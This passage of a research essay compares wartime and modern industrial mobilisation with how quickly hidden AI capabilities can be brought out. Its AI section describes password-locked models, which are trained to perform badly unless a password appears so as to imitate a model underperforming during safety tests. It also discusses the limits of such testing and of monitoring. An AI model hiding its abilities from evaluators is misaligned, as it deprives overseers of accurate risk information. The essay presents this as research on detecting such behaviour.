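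Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, a National Defense University study, rejects the word "miracle" as a description of American war production. The United States set up its first agency to study mobilisation in August 1939 and its final supervisory agency in May 1943. Although it had abundant raw materials, a large skilled workforce and two oceans protecting its factories from enemy bombers, its munitions output peaked only in late 1943 and early 1944. Cancian, Saxton and colleagues (2020), in *Industrial Mobilization*, similarly find that American forces were not fully equipped until late 1943 or early 1944.

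Some of this time was spent deciding. In the summer of 1940 Congress cut the permitted profit on aircraft contracts from 12% to 8% of cost, and manufacturers refused to sign. Seven weeks after Congress voted money for 4,000 aircraft, the War Department had contracts for 33. Congress gave way in October. Car sales were also booming, and no carmaker wanted to convert its factories while its rivals went on selling cars.

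The car companies also underestimated what they could do. They claimed they could convert only 10 to 15% of their machine tools, while union leaders and toolmakers estimated 50%. The figure in June 1942 was 66%. Wanek reports that a senior War Department official later accused the companies of supplying inaccurate data, but finds no direct evidence that they did so deliberately. Owners who would rather not use a latent capability may be an unreliable source for estimates of it.

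A little preparation could save a lot of time. From 1939 the War Department placed "educational orders", small contracts that let a company practise making a weapon before anyone needed it in quantity. Winchester estimated that one such order let it start full production of the M1 rifle a year sooner.

### Ventilators, vaccines, shells and drones

More recent emergencies had very different bottlenecks.

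| Case | Decision | First output | Large scale | Already in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM and Ventec ventilators | March 2020 | April 2020 | 30,000 made by about the end of August 2020 | A working design and an electronics plant |
| Moderna's mRNA vaccine | January 2020 | Trial batch in February 2020, public use in December | 100 million doses shipped to the US government by the end of March 2021 | Years of research and a small plant |
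| US 155 mm artillery shells | During 2022 | Extra shells from lines already running | About 40,000 a month in 2025, short of a target of 100,000 | Old plants making about 14,000 a month |
| Ukrainian first-person-view (FPV) drones | No single date; a state drone programme began in July 2022 | 2022, in volunteer workshops | Over a million a year in 2024 | Imported hobby parts and people who could assemble them |

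GM delivered its first ventilators four weeks after announcing the partnership. It was copying a product that another company already made and sold, so it skipped the redesign that had taken Ford so much time. By the time GM completed the order, American hospitals needed far fewer ventilators than planners had feared in March, and many of the machines went into storage.

Moderna had its first trial batch 25 days after finalizing the vaccine's design. Testing and approval took another ten months, so making the vaccine faster in February would have saved almost no time. The company saved time by expanding its manufacturing during the trials, and public money covered much of the financial risk if the vaccine failed.

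Shells are simple by comparison, and the United States was already making them, but output still took three years to roughly triple, growing by a factor of about 1.4 a year. The Army needed more metal casings, propellant and explosive all at once, and the country had stopped making TNT in the 1980s. A new casing plant in Texas did not open until 2024. Peacetime buying had left little spare capacity. Cancian and colleagues calculated in 2020 that replacing the American stock of major weapons would take an average of 8.4 years, even at surge production rates.

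Ukraine's drone makers avoided most of these problems because they did not need purpose-built factories. People could assemble a small drone by hand from parts that Chinese companies already made in bulk. Much of Ukraine's latent capability was therefore in China's supply chain, and China could have cut off access to it.

The ventilators and the vaccine are famous partly because they worked. A fair average would also include emergency projects that never delivered anything useful. The American aircraft programme had some of these. One plant in New Orleans cost more than $23 million and made two cargo aircraft before the war ended.

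### Stepnogorsk, a plant built to wait

A government can also build a factory and deliberately leave it idle. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union built a biological-weapons plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which was to start full production if Moscow ordered mobilisation. The Soviet Union had already joined the treaty that bans such weapons. The plant's capacity is usually estimated at about 300 tonnes of anthrax over a mobilisation period of several months.

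The order never came, and the plant never went into full production. After the Soviet Union broke up, Kazakhstan dismantled it with American help. The 300 tonnes are therefore an estimate of what the plant could have made, which production never tested. Building a standby plant in advance removes the wait for construction, but the plant may still be slow to reach full output. In early 1943, Willow Run had its building, many of its tools and more than 37,000 workers, and was still far from its planned output.

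### How fast robot production could grow

Wartime factories are also evidence about AI, because very capable AI would still need machines to act in the physical world. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report from the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) ask what would happen if robots suddenly became useful enough to create enormous demand. They compare yearly growth before and after past shocks. The last column below shows growth after each shock divided by growth before it.

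| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1× | 4.65× | 4.7 |
| World FPV drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 |
| US and EU shells, war in Ukraine | about 1× | 1.7× | 1.7 |

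Denain and Rivière use a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2, based on the cases they consider most comparable. This range leaves out the rubber and drone figures, which would widen it considerably. The drone figure is puzzling, because they report that Ukraine's production grew from artisan workshops to over 2 million drones a year. Perhaps existing output in the rest of the world hides most of that growth.

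Production of four-legged robots, for example, doubles every ten months, which is growth of 2.3 times a year. Multiplying that rate by 1.4 gives 3.2 times a year, and multiplying it by 2.2 gives about 5. Production would then double roughly every seven months at the lower rate and every five at the higher, close to the published range of five to eight. Production of established products such as drones and robot vacuum cleaners now doubles about every three years, and the report estimates that it would double every 10 to 16 months after a shock.

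Production of humanoid robots is already doubling every six months, but only about 16,000 were made in 2025. Most buyers want them for research or marketing, so Denain and Rivière do not trust the trend.

Building new factories would also delay the response. The report estimates that a new factory would take six to nine months to build in China, regardless of cost, and two years or more in most Western countries. American companies could convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. Tesla's Shanghai factory produced trial cars eight months after construction began, about half the time Willow Run needed for its first bomber. Tesla was building a product it already made elsewhere, so GM's twelve weeks may be the better comparison.

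Precision reducers, gears that trade a motor's speed for turning force, limit the production of humanoid robots more than any other component. Current world output would support about 500,000 humanoids a year even if every suitable reducer went into one.

If the shock came at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. Applying the wartime speed-ups without adjustment gives 10 to 30 million. The lower figures seem more believable because they allow for the months in which a new factory makes nothing.

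### Could all physical output grow tenfold?

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) considers the whole physical economy. Before robots replace manual workers, AI could direct them through cameras and headsets, reorganise their factories and coordinate large projects. The note estimates that workers would become about twice as productive and firms about three times as well run. If people who now work at desks moved to manual jobs, the manual workforce could double:

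$$2 \times 3 \times 2 = 12, \text{ rounded to about } 10.$$

Forethought gives no date for this, saying only that the rollout could in principle be quite quick. It calls the work a rough research note and has limited confidence in the methods.

The multiplication probably counts some gains twice. The factor of three comes from comparing top firms with average ones, but top firms may have better workers and machines. If the comparison already includes the gain from better workers, the total falls from 12 to 6. Doubling the workforce also helps only where the new people have equipment to use. They could run a second shift on idle machines, but would add nothing at a power station that already runs all night.

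American aircraft production gives some idea of how much factories can gain from better organisation. Measured by weight, yearly airframe output grew more than fortyfold between 1940 and 1944. Floor space grew nearly elevenfold between the start of 1940 and the end of 1944, so each square foot yielded about four times as much. Manufacturers had moved from hand-building to assembly lines and were running more shifts. This fourfold gain makes Forethought's estimate less implausible, but most of the wartime growth still needed new factories, and the industry had a great deal to gain because it had been unusually backward.

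Once robots can do all manual work, Forethought expects their number to double in about a year at first. One of its calculations uses the value of American manufacturing's buildings and machines, which is about twice the value the industry adds each year. That ratio suggests two years per doubling, and Forethought expects better management by AI to shorten this to one year or less.

An economy cannot immediately put all its output into growth. The United States makes many consumer goods and services but relatively little of the machinery and metal that new factories need. In input-output modelling from 2026, which tracks what each industry buys from the others, this mix is the main limit on how fast the economy can grow. Even with labour fully automated, American energy production would take around four years to double. The next doubling would take about half as long, because by then the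 economy would be making more machinery and metal.

| Estimate | Who does the work | Main limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière | People, with ordinary human managers | New factories and precision gears | 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is plausible |
| Forethought, before full automation | People directed by AI | How efficiently a person can work | About ten times today's physical output, with no date |
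| Forethought, after full automation | Robots directed by AI | Time to build robots and factories | Robots double in about a year at first |
| Input-output model | Machines, using today's techniques | Too little machinery, metal and power | Energy output doubles in about four years |

These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Robots could double every year while energy production took four years to double, since robots start as a tiny part of the economy. The estimates mainly disagree about how much more AI could get out of existing machines. Forethought assumes it could get a lot more. The input-output model assumes that every industry keeps its present techniques, although running equipment around the clock shortens its timetable considerably. Denain and Rivière leave out AI management.

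How fast American production grew during the war depends on whether one measures a single industry or the whole economy. Airframe output grew more than fortyfold in four years, while total industrial output only tripled between 1939 and 1944, according to Gropman, and gross national product rose by 52%. The country could expand one industry that fast because it could take steel, tools and workers from the others, which it could not have done if it had tried to expand every industry at once.

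## Experiments on hidden skills in AI models

Nobody can yet list an AI model's skills by inspecting its weights, so experimenters have to infer them from what the model does.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes showing a skill from having it. A model shows a skill if it gives good answers across a representative set of problems. It has the skill if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so, and a prompt is reasonable only if it doesn't supply the skill. For example, a reasonable prompt can tell a model to act as a professional translator but can't include a French–English dictionary. A skill the model has is hidden from anyone who doesn't know such a prompt.

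By this definition, a model has a skill if it gives good answers to even one reasonable prompt, so repeated failures can't prove that it lacks the skill, because the next prompt might work. Ordinary prompting can also be unreliable. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), prompting's success at bringing out a hidden skill varied widely between copies of a model trained from different random starting points. Two other methods, one of which adjusted the model's internal values directly, worked consistently across the copies.

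To find out how good an elicitation method is, experimenters therefore need a skill that they already know is there.

### Locking a skill behind a password

Greenblatt and colleagues got around this problem by hiding skills themselves. For most tasks, they did it like this:

1. They took an open model with about seven billion weights and trained it to do one task well, such as writing code.
2. They trained a weaker model to imitate the strong one. It attempted the task properly but usually got it wrong.
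3. They took a fresh copy of the original large model and trained it on answers from both. If a prompt contained a password, the model learned to give the strong model's answer. If the password was missing or wrong, it learned to give the weak model's.
4. They then tried to restore the skill by further training, without using the password.

The locked model's score with the password shows how much skill there is to recover. Without the password, the model looks much weaker. This imitates the case that most worries safety testers, in which a model performs below its real ability during a test.

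The researchers mostly used fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples. On tasks with long answers, such as coding and maths, one good worked example was often enough to restore most of the skill, and 512 examples were not much better than four. Restoring the skill on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because each multiple-choice answer contains less information. A choice between four letters carries at most two bits, so 300 answers carry at most 600 bits, which is probably less than one long piece of code.

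Training on one branch of maths also restored the model's skill in the others, even when the researchers had locked each branch with its own password.

How well restoration worked depended on what the experimenters had to train with.

| Available to the experimenter | Result |
|---|---|
| Good worked answers in code or maths | Nearly all of the skill came back |
| Good reference answers for explaining mistakes in code | Scores rose quickly but stayed well below the ceiling |
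| Mediocre answers from another model | Scores passed that model's own but often stayed far below the ceiling, however many answers there were |
| Only a way to mark answers, with a locked model that is sometimes right | Most of the skill came back in code and in explaining mistakes |
| Only a way to mark answers, with a locked model that is almost never right | Training was slow or failed completely |

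The last two rows describe reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and trains on its more successful attempts. In one version, the locked model tried 640 problems per round, and the researchers kept the best 64 answers for training. They repeated this 50 times. To use invented numbers, suppose the locked model gets 10% of its answers right. Each round then produces about 64 correct answers, enough to fill the training set. If it gets only 0.1% right, most rounds produce one correct answer or none, and the model trains almost entirely on mistakes. This is why reinforcement learning worked badly on maths when the researchers had locked the model to imitate a very weak one.

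Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. If mediocre demonstrations bring out only part of a skill, a low score after such training is weak evidence that the model lacks the skill. For a skill beyond any human expert, good demonstrations might not exist.

### Changing 100 weights out of billions

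Fine-tuning normally changes a very large number of weights, which makes it hard to tell how much the training added. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that reduced this problem by training only a small number of randomly chosen weights. Training 10 to 100 weights closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it.

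The measure is

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{score after limited training} - \text{original score}}{\text{score after full fine-tuning} - \text{original score}}$$

Suppose a model scores 20% before training and 80% after full fine-tuning. A score of 50% after limited training would then recover half the gap. The measure uses the fully fine-tuned model's score as the ceiling, so it misses any skill that full fine-tuning also fails to bring out. "Up to half" describes the best results rather than the average.

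At 16 bits each, 100 weights hold 1,600 bits, as much as 200 characters of plain text. A course in mathematics wouldn't fit in that space, so most of what the model needed must already have been in the frozen weights. But 200 characters is enough for an instruction such as "work step by step and finish with a single letter", so some of the recovered gap may come from learning how to present an answer.

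Adjusting only a few weights can still take a lot of computing time, because the experimenter has to run the whole model on the examples to work out how to change even one weight.

### Teaching or revealing

In all these experiments, further training might teach the skill instead of revealing it. This is less of a concern for password-locked models, because they perform well when given the password, which shows that they already had the skill. But training on the weak model's bad answers slightly raised scores on two of the four main tasks, so some of the recovery may come from disrupting the lock. Greenblatt and colleagues found this effect much too small to explain their main results.

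Researchers can't use a password to check whether a model has a natural skill. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes measuring how much information a model absorbs in training that it can use on new examples. Revealing a skill took orders of magnitude less of this information than teaching one to a comparable level, and sometimes a few bits from a single example were enough to bring out much of a model's best performance. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge. A companion paper, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), gives the definitions and proofs.

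The measure separates clear cases better than borderline ones. A model that can do every step of a calculation except one might need only a few bits to complete it. Whether those bits reveal the skill or supply its missing part is partly a matter of definition.

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes fine-tuning different sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 on 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length. The version with 32 billion weights recovered substantial reasoning performance, while the versions with 1.5 billion and 7 billion gained little or got worse. This suggests that the largest version already had part of the skill, because the smaller ones should also have benefited if the 29 solutions contained all of it.

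That fits the idea that the larger model already had most of the skill, but the size comparison can't rule out that larger models learn new things from fewer examples.

Whether training reveals a skill or teaches it matters less for estimating activation time than for safety testing. If 29 examples are enough, the skill can be put to use after a short training run either way.

### Planted skills may be unusually easy to recover

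Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons to think that the skills they hid by locking models are easier to recover than skills that models naturally fail to use. Training a model to hide a skill can teach it a simple rule, such as "answer badly unless the password appears", whereas a natural failure may depend on context in a more complicated way. The researchers also trained the large model to do each task well before hiding the skill, which may have made the skill unusually easy to recover. Finally, the locked model imitated a weak model that at least attempted each task, so some of its attempts succeeded and reinforcement learning could build on them.

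They tested part of this worry on small models (18 million weights each) that applied chains of simple functions to four-digit inputs. Some of these models learned the task first and got the lock afterwards. Others had the lock from the start of training and needed two to four times as much data to unlock to the same extent. The number of examples was still small, but a toy task can't show how large the difference would be in a big model.

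The Qwen experiment is more reassuring because nobody had hidden the reasoning skill. It also shows that natural elicitation can fail completely when the model is too small.

The size of a natural gap also depends on the kind of skill. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares the scores of raw models, straight after pre-training, with the best scores that post-trained models reach for the same pre-training compute. The raw models come close on tests of knowledge but are far behind on maths reasoning and following instructions. Some score lower than other raw models trained with less compute, so a raw model's score can be a poor guide to what it could do a few weeks later.

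### What post-training and better agents were worth in 2024

The most direct measurement of these gains in 2024 used versions of GPT-4, which is now several generations old. METR (2024), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, ran them as agents, using software that let them take a series of actions with tools. The 195 tasks included fixing servers, building simple websites and answering hard questions with web access.

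| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 after pre-training only, in a basic harness | 5% |
| GPT-4 after OpenAI's post-training up to June 2023, in the same harness | 30% |
| The June 2023 model in METR's best harness | 38% |

OpenAI's post-training therefore had about as large an effect as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best harness. METR's own improvements added eight percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They included better tools and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step.

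The 5% is probably too low. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, and better prompts would have narrowed the gap. The eight points could also be less than what was possible, because METR couldn't freely retrain the weights and skipped several obvious techniques. Two popular open-source harnesses did worse than METR's basic one with the same model.

Points on one test are hard to compare with points on another, so *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same benefit. It covers five kinds of improvement: tools, prompting, harnesses, choosing between several answers, and generating better training data. Epoch AI's summary of the same research (2023) puts some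 of these gains at 5 to 20 times the training compute, for less than 1% of the cost.

One can convert such a gain into years of ordinary progress:

$$\text{years} = \frac{\log(\text{compute-equivalent gain})}{\log(\text{yearly growth in training compute})}$$

If developers quadruple their training compute every year, a gain of 5 equals about 14 months of growth and a gain of 20 equals about 26 months.

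These figures apply to particular tasks. A calculator might improve a model's arithmetic as much as an enormous increase in compute would, but do nothing for its poetry. Multiplying the gains from several techniques would also double-count any errors that more than one of them fixes. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel used the same unit to make forecasts in 2024, and admitted that their write-up contained a lot of guesswork.

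### When one AI model writes the harness for another

METR's staff built their harnesses themselves, but in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had stronger models build harnesses for weaker ones. They gave each builder model 195 questions with answers and asked it to write software that would help a weaker model without changing that model's weights. The questions came from four tests of whether a reader can follow what different people know, believe or want. The answer to a typical question depends on whether someone saw an object being moved. The researchers then ran the finished harness on 3,900 questions.

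Averaged over five builders, accuracy rose by 0.262 for GPT-5.4-mini (from 0.488 to 0.750) and by 0.110 for Gemini-3.5-flash (from 0.761 to 0.871).

| Test | GPT-5.4-mini, before and after | Gemini-3.5-flash, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 0.50, 0.89 | 0.49, 0.92 |
| Hi-ToM | 0.57, 0.73 | 0.82, 0.77 |
| MMToM-QA | 0.41, 0.70 | 0.75, 0.84 |
| MuMA-ToM | 0.47, 0.71 | 0.98, 0.96 |

Almost all of Gemini's gain came from BigToM. Gemini did worse with a harness than without one in nine of the 20 combinations of the five builders' harnesses and the four tests, while GPT-5.4-mini did not do worse in any. Extra rules and instructions can spoil answers that a model would otherwise get right, and Gemini got more answers right without a harness.

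Qian and colleagues conclude that harnesses mainly recover ability that a model already has but doesn't use reliably. Their evidence is that gains were largest where a model had the most room to improve. But a model that already scores 98% can't gain 20 points, so this pattern would appear even if their conclusion were wrong.

Their records of how the harnesses produced answers suggest a different explanation. Many answers came from ordinary code written by the builder, without GPT-5.4-mini doing the reasoning. On BigToM, code or fixed rules answered about 94% of questions in the runs that kept such records. In one run, code or fixed rules answered every question on all four tests and accuracy was still 0.879, so by the dictionary standard that harness supplied the skill.

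Having GPT-5.4-mini write its own harness is a fairer test of its latent ability. When it did, its accuracy rose by 0.17 to 0.22. Code answered many of those questions too, but GPT-5.4-mini had written the code, so the ability was its own.

### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

ARC Prize published two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a second one. The standard harness lets the model keep notes it chooses to write, but discards its private reasoning between requests. The second harness keeps that reasoning and condenses the history when a session gets too long. Remembering earlier theories helps a lot when a player has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game.

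The headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort. When both harnesses use the maximum level, the score rises from 62.7% with the first to 98.6% with the second, and the cost of the run falls from about $26,000 to $17,000. Across all runs, the second harness was about 3.7 times faster.

OpenAI had found the same problem with its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, and its oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Switching on the two memory settings raised the model's score on the public puzzles from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this explanation, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support it.

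Astra needed both the harness's memory features and an ability that the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lacked to reach its higher score. Similar memory features took GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3%, though on a different set of puzzles, so TNW goes too far in crediting Astra's score to the harness rather than the model.

ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models under the same minimal conditions, and the other to see what a model can do with its developer's own memory features. OpenAI's ChatGPT and its coding product Codex already use those features. The extra 36 points were therefore latent in the standard test, but users of those products already had the memory features that produced them.

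### Hours, days and a year of work

Some of these experiments give enough detail to estimate how long elicitation takes.

| Change | Reported effort |
|---|---|
| Restoring a locked skill from worked examples | About 1 GPU-hour per run |
| Restoring a locked skill by marking answers | About 3 GPU-hours per run |
| Prompting raw GPT-4 to act as an agent | A day or two of staff time |
| METR's series of harnesses | Versions from about a year of development |
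| Writing a harness for the belief questions | About five rounds of testing, and roughly 500 to 1,600 lines of code |
| Improving GPT-5.6 Sol's memory in ARC-AGI-3 | Two settings |

A GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for an hour. Each attempt in the password experiments used a single chip and took one to three hours. Greenblatt and colleagues made around 4,000 training runs, using about 4,000 GPU-hours. With 100 chips, the runs would take less than two days.

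Those models were small by today's standards. If the computing needed grows in proportion to the number of weights, a model 100 times larger would need about 100 GPU-hours for each training run on worked examples. That would take about an hour on 100 GPUs, if the work can be split among them without losing efficiency.

The figures leave out the time needed to write good examples or build a reliable way of marking answers, as well as the time before anyone suspects that the skill is there. OpenAI's staff had to study the model's failed games to learn that its memory was the problem, which they then fixed by changing settings. Activation can take a few hours once someone knows what is missing, but a company that doesn't know may leave the skill unused for the whole life of the model.

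### Do current models still have a large overhang?

Researchers disagree about how much skill in AI models remains unelicited. Those who think there is a lot point out that companies start building the next model long before anyone has fully explored the current one. People have kept finding better ways to use old models for years after their release. On this view, a tester who finds no dangerous skill today can rule it out only if they are better at elicitation than everyone who will try over the next few years.

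Others think that developers have already used up most of the easy gains, at least in coding and other tasks where software can check the answers. Large-scale reinforcement learning is a form of elicitation, and developers now do a great deal of it. When a current model fails to follow the logic of unfamiliar code, the mistake often looks like poor reasoning, which a better prompt won't fix. An elaborate prompt may also contain a person's analysis of the problem, in which case part of the gain comes from that person's work.

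A better harness can add a great deal when the original lacks something basic, but much less otherwise. This may explain why METR's small gain from better harnesses seems to support the second group while Astra's 36 points seem to support the first. METR started from a harness that already worked reasonably well, whereas ARC Prize's standard harness deliberately leaves out memory that OpenAI's products provide.

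The overhang is probably largest in long, messy tasks such as running a small business or operating ordinary desktop software. Success at these tasks is hard to score automatically, and developers have worked on them less than on coding. Some people who doubt that coding has a large overhang accept that these tasks may have one.

One could test the disagreement by taking the best model from 18 months ago, applying everything people have learned since, and seeing whether it matches today's best. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* comes closest to such a result. The company, which makes agent software, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the company's own harness, compared with 30.16% on the leaderboard. If the claim holds up, a weaker model with a better harness can match Astra on this test. But the company ran the test itself, on a product it wants people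 to use, and the two scores may not come from the same puzzles.

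## Organisations that put AI to use or held it back

A company can copy a trained AI model almost at once, because the model is a file of weights. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up one terabyte, which a data-centre link carrying 10 gigabytes a second can send to another group of chips in under two minutes. Each copy has all the model's skills from the start, whereas Ford had to hire and train workers for its bomber plant one at a time.

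The number of copies of a model that can run at once depends on the chips available, and a developer that has just finished a large training run has a lot of chips.

### Half a million copies on the training chips

Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10²⁶ operations on a training run that lasts 100 days. The finished model has a trillion weights. Running it takes about two operations per weight for each token, the short piece of text that a model reads or writes in one step, so each token takes 2 × 10¹² operations. If every copy writes 50 tokens a second, then

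$$\text{speed of the training chips} = \frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{100 \times 86{,}400} \approx 5.8 \times 10^{19} \text{ operations a second}$$

$$\text{copies} = \frac{5.8 \times 10^{19}}{2 \times 10^{12} \times 50} \approx 580{,}000$$

This assumes that the developer uses every training chip to run the model, and that the chips do as many useful operations a second as they did in training. Neither is likely. A chip that writes text one token at a time must repeatedly fetch weights from memory, so it spends much of its time waiting for data. One fetch can serve many copies of the model at once, but long documents use up the memory this requires. The developer also needs chips to serve customers and train its next model.

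If the chips ran the model at a fifth of their training efficiency and the developer kept half of them for other work (both fractions are invented), the number of copies would fall to 58,000. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's safety monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, which would reduce the number to about 48,000.

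Today's companies could carry out the training run in the example. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). With 100,000 chips, the example gives about six copies per chip.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported roughly 30,000 agents, about 5% of the 580,000 in the example. The two numbers aren't quite comparable, because an agent spends some of its time waiting for a program to finish or a person to answer, while each copy in the example writes without stopping. Anthropic also decides how many agents to run, so its figure is weak evidence of how many it could run.

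### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a toolkit for running and packaging JavaScript programs, used a group of copies of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the job took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. He thinks a small team would have needed a year, during which it could not have fixed bugs or added features.

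The rewriting itself took only about two days of this. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how Sumner ran four groups of 16 Claudes to work through 535,496 lines of Zig. Each change also went through two further AI reviews. None of the new code would compile (turn into a working program) at first, and Claude spent another 12 hours or so fixing about 1,600 errors. That leaves more than eight days for the other steps.

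Sumner is not a neutral source. He discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he did much of the port with a version of Claude Fable 5 that was not yet public. His figure of a year of human work is an estimate, since nobody did the port by hand for comparison.

Translating a program is also unusually well suited to AI. The old program shows exactly what the new one should do, so nobody has to find out what users want, and anyone can check the result by running both versions.

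Getting the port to users took longer than writing it. Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, has used the Rust version since 17 June 2026. But the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that when he checked on 19 July, the latest stable release of Bun still dated from 12 May and did not include the port. Sumner writes that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise barely anyone noticed. That is a success for a translation, but it also means that what Sumner estimates to be a year's worth of programming changed very little for Claude Code's users.

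### A company that asked for twice as much code

Most organisations can't hand over a whole project like this. They have to fit AI into work people are already doing, which is much slower than switching on the software.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues merge once they accept it. In June 2025, the company's technology chief emailed the engineers asking them to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. The company gave them commercial AI tools with no spending limits.

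The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The company met its target only in the tenth month. Very little changed when the email went out. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more, reaching about 1.5 times the old level after three months and twice the old level after nine.

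Output across the company was rising anyway, so AI can't be credited with all of the doubling. He and colleagues prefer an estimate of 1.46 times, which compares each developer with co-workers in the same month. Two stricter methods, which compare AI users only with people who had not yet started, give increases of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant. He and colleagues argue that these methods are too strict, because they count the surge of early 2026 as a general trend when much of it probably came from AI. The estimates vary widely even though the company keeps good records.

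It is also unclear how much of the ten months went on learning to use the tools. Anthropic released three new Claude models during the study, and the last two were much better at coding. The researchers tried to separate the effect of better models from that of practice but could not, because a made-up release date in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. If much of the gain came from better models, the company spent part of those ten months waiting for models that a company starting today would already have.

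The extra code created a queue at the review stage. Pull requests across the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

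The share of changes the company had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality but weaker evidence against slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

Other workplaces would probably gain less. This company was enthusiastic about AI and let its monthly spending on Claude Code rise from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. Even there, developers gained about 44% in parts of the code created since 2022 and only 12% in older parts, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. A bank with thirty-year-old software is unlikely to see a doubling in ten months.

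Human review is also less common for some of the code that AI developers publish. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. At least one person other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. For pull requests from people who run fleets of AI agents, the rate fell below 30%. But those people got only about half of their work reviewed in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so the agents can't explain the whole gap.

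### More code than finished software

Companies want more finished software that people use, but the number of pull requests measures only changes to code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised the number of commits, which are saved changes to code, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

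The gains shrank at each later step. MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, reports that the 180% rise in coding led to about 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Quartz (2026) reports a wider gap from the same research, with 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases. Demirer and colleagues found that in four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately but total usage did not rise. People have limited time for their phones, though, so total usage would not reflect improvements in the apps they already use.

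Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the steps that people still do, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which is close to zero, the value at which neither can replace the other at all.

A simple version of the standard formula shows what such a low number means. Let *A* be the output of the steps that AI speeds up and *H* the output of the steps left to people. Both start at 1, and the illustration gives them equal weight:

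$$\text{finished output} = \left(\frac{A^{-3} + H^{-3}}{2}\right)^{-1/3}$$

The exponent of −3 comes from the elasticity: (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. If AI raises *A* by 180%, to 2.8, finished output rises to 1.24. Even if *A* were infinite, output would reach only 1.26. With *A* at 2.8, if people also got through their own steps 50% faster, output would rise to 1.80.

On these assumptions, a company that already writes code 2.8 times as fast would gain almost nothing by writing it even faster, and much more by changing how people plan, review and test. The timing of most of the benefit depends on that reorganisation, which takes months. However, the formula treats the human steps as fixed. Once AI can do some of the reviewing, as it already does at the company that He and colleagues studied, those steps move from *H* to *A* and the limit rises.

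### Anthropic's account of its own automation

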